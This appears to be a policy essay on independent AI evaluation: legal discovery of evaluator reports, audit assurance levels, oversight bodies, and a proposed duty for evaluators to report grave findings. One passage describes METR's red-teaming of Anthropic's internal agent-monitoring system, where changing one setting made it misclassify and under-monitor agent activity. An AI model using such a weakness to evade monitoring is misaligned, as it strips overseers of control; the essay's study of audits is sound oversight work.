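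Companies sometimes try to keep a damaging report out of court by having their lawyers commission it. Capital One, an American bank, tried this after a large data breach in 2019, but a federal court ordered it to hand over a security consultant's report on the breach, as Charnock and colleagues note. The bank argued that the consultant had prepared the report for litigation, but the court thought the bank would have wanted much the same report for business reasons anyway. An embedded evaluator's report would probably be even harder to keep out of court, because evaluators write much of it to inform people outside the company.

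A developer that invites evaluators in ends up with a careful record of its failings that it would not otherwise have, and a court can later order it to hand that record over. Charnock and colleagues worry that this could make developers less willing to take part or to give deep access while assessments remain voluntary.

It seems better for evaluators to keep a full record somewhere secure and rely on protective orders than to reduce the risk by holding less. They could work only on the developer's computers, take no copies away, and leave their notes with a third party, which would protect trade secrets and leave fewer places for a court to look. But an evaluator with no records of its own can't easily show that a developer pressed it to soften a finding, or defend itself against a claim that it misread the evidence.

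Hazardous detail needs more care than that, because an ordinary protective order is mainly meant to keep trade secrets from competitors and may be too weak for instructions on growing a virus. In American patent cases, according to Charnock and colleagues, the other side's experts read source code on a secured computer and can't take copies away, and every inspection is logged. An evaluator could ask a court to handle a dangerous transcript the same way.

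### Two designs for an audit system

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four "AI Assurance Levels" to show how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and mainly judges a particular system. Brundage and colleagues consider level 1 the best of current practice and recommend it as a baseline. Level 2, their near-term goal for the leading companies, requires the auditor to see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the company as a whole. At level 4, the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. Levels 3 and 4 are not feasible yet.

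The levels would help an official interpret a reassuring report. At level 1, "we found no serious problem" might only mean that the company hadn't shown the auditor evidence of one.

Higher levels require the auditor to see more secrets, so the proposal depends on deep but secure access. For the most sensitive material, Brundage and colleagues suggest showing it on site to only part of the audit team, or having AI summarise it so the auditors never see the original. The AI summary is the riskier option. The AI agents METR used to read transcripts at OpenAI made mistakes, which the investigators caught only because they could check the originals.

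Under this design, the public might get a summary or a redacted report, while the company's board and executives get the full text. Regulators also get the full text "in some cases", which is a weak guarantee if the company decides which cases. The design is stronger on overseeing the auditors. Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation, modelled on the board that oversees the accountants of American listed companies. Auditors would then face a risk from being too lenient as well as from being too harsh.

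Kalkar and colleagues propose giving the developer much less control. Before testing starts, the IVO would write down its question, the version it will test and the evidence it needs. A separate oversight body would check that the request was proportionate and that the IVO could keep the information safe. A company that objected to a request would have to offer an alternative, and if the two sides still disagreed, an arbitrator would make a binding decision. Kalkar and colleagues compare this with the EU's Digital Services Act, under which researchers must show that their requests for data from online platforms are necessary and proportionate.

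If the evidence still doesn't arrive, the IVO can report that it had too little to reach a conclusion, so a company can't pass by withholding information. As an example of what can go wrong otherwise, Kalkar and colleagues cite Michigan's unemployment agency, which depended on an outside software company for data about its own automated system. The agency failed to give the state's auditor credible, complete and timely data, which hampered later audits.

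The findings would go out in several versions. The company and the oversight body would always get the full record, including confidential material. If the company had to correct something, the relevant regulator or court would get full access too. A business that used the model would learn how it performed in that business's own setting, but not the developer's trade secrets. Standards bodies and policymakers would get anonymized lessons from many evaluations, and the public would get a statement of what the IVO had tested, the overall result and its limits.

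This would solve much of the evaluator's problem with telling governments. The oversight body might be part of a government agency and would receive the full record every time. The evaluator would never have to decide whether to inform on its client, and the developer would have no reason to single it out for doing so. But the body would hold trade secrets and hazardous details from every company it oversaw, making it an even more attractive target for hackers than METR.

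Kalkar and colleagues also want to separate the company that pays from the organisation that evaluates it, through a fund that doesn't burden taxpayers. If a company disputed a finding on technical grounds, the fund's administrator would choose another IVO to review it and pay for the review from a protected reserve. The idea comes from Britain's financial regulator, which can order an independent expert review of a firm.

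This process would be slow, so it would suit an annual audit or a review of a product already in use better than a test just before launch, unless the law delayed the launch. A single dispute over access could easily last longer than the few days evaluators sometimes get with an unreleased model.

The two papers also disagree about the purpose of an audit. Kalkar and colleagues think the current laws focus too narrowly on leading developers and catastrophes. They want IVOs to check how AI affects people in ordinary use, such as when employers use it to screen job applicants. They are also wary of embedded evaluators because developers largely set the terms. Several of them work for organisations that might gain from a wider market for evaluation. Even so, an employer needs to know whether a screening tool is fair, and testing whether the underlying model can help make a weapon won't show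 that.

### Whether evaluators should have to report grave findings

American financial auditors already have a limited duty of this kind. Charnock and colleagues note that professional rules bind these auditors to confidentiality, and cite a securities law that restricts auditors' moves into senior jobs at their clients. The same law sets out what auditors must do when they learn that a listed company may have broken the law.

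The auditor first tells management and makes sure the board's audit committee knows. If the illegal act is material and the company doesn't deal with it properly, the auditor may have to report to the full board, which then has one business day to notify the Securities and Exchange Commission. If the auditor doesn't receive a copy of that notice in time, it has to send the commission its own report, even if it resigns. Nobody can hold the auditor liable in a private lawsuit for what it says in that report.

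This procedure keeps a problem confidential as long as the company is dealing with it, so most problems never have to reach the government. An auditor that does report one is also harder to accuse of betraying its client, because the law requires the report.

Charnock and colleagues propose something similar for embedded evaluators. A serious finding would go first to a senior employee responsible for safety, then to the board or another oversight body if the company didn't deal with it. In exceptional cases, the evaluator would send a largely unredacted report to a government body.

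METR's first embedded assessment, in March 2026, shows why the later steps matter. A METR staff member spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI agents, and found that changing one setting could make the system misclassify an agent's activity and become much less likely to monitor it. Anthropic took less than 24 hours to fix another of the bugs METR found. But METR's public report describes no agreed procedure in case Anthropic refused to fix them.

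The main argument against a duty to report is that developers would share less with evaluators. The reported disputes over publication in the autumn's negotiations make that fear reasonable. A developer could give evaluators narrower assignments, hold awkward conversations without them, or stop inviting them to do evaluations. Evaluators might also avoid asking a question if they feared having to report the answer.

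While assessments are voluntary, a strict duty to report could leave the government knowing less than before, because developers could refuse to let evaluators in. This concern is much weaker for a compulsory audit like the one in Illinois, which the developer can't refuse. The developer can still hide things from the auditor, though, so a duty to report would work best alongside a legal right of access.

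Until then, contracts could permit a report without requiring it. An evaluator might have the right to warn a government if it had told the board about a grave danger and the board had not acted by an agreed date. A developer that intends to fix serious problems would give up very little by accepting this. If a developer refused, the evaluator could say so in its public description of the terms.

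The threshold for reporting is harder to set. Kalkar and colleagues describe a draft bill from Anthropic under which the government would act only on an "imminent catastrophic risk" that could kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. That standard may be defensible for forcing a company to stop, but it is too high for a report, because an evaluator will rarely be that sure. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face might not meet it. If an evaluator reports something that turns out to be harmless, officials lose some time and the developer has to answer questions, but waiting for certainty could do far more harm. The threshold can't be too low either, or officials will have to search for the urgent warnings among hundreds of minor ones.

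Evaluators also need a suitable government body to tell. In Europe, the AI Office has legal power over developers and a duty to keep their secrets. The United States has no close federal equivalent. CAISI has the expertise but tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. The FTC can compel companies to answer its questions, but it mainly protects consumers and competition. An evaluator that volunteered information during the agency's investigation would also appear to other developers to be helping build a case against the developer hosting it.

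Developers would more readily accept a technical agency that didn't bring prosecutions itself, though the agency would still have to pass on evidence of serious lawbreaking. The evaluator could first send the agency a one-page report describing the danger, the evidence for it and the developer's response, and hold back the dangerous details until the agency had somewhere safe to keep them.
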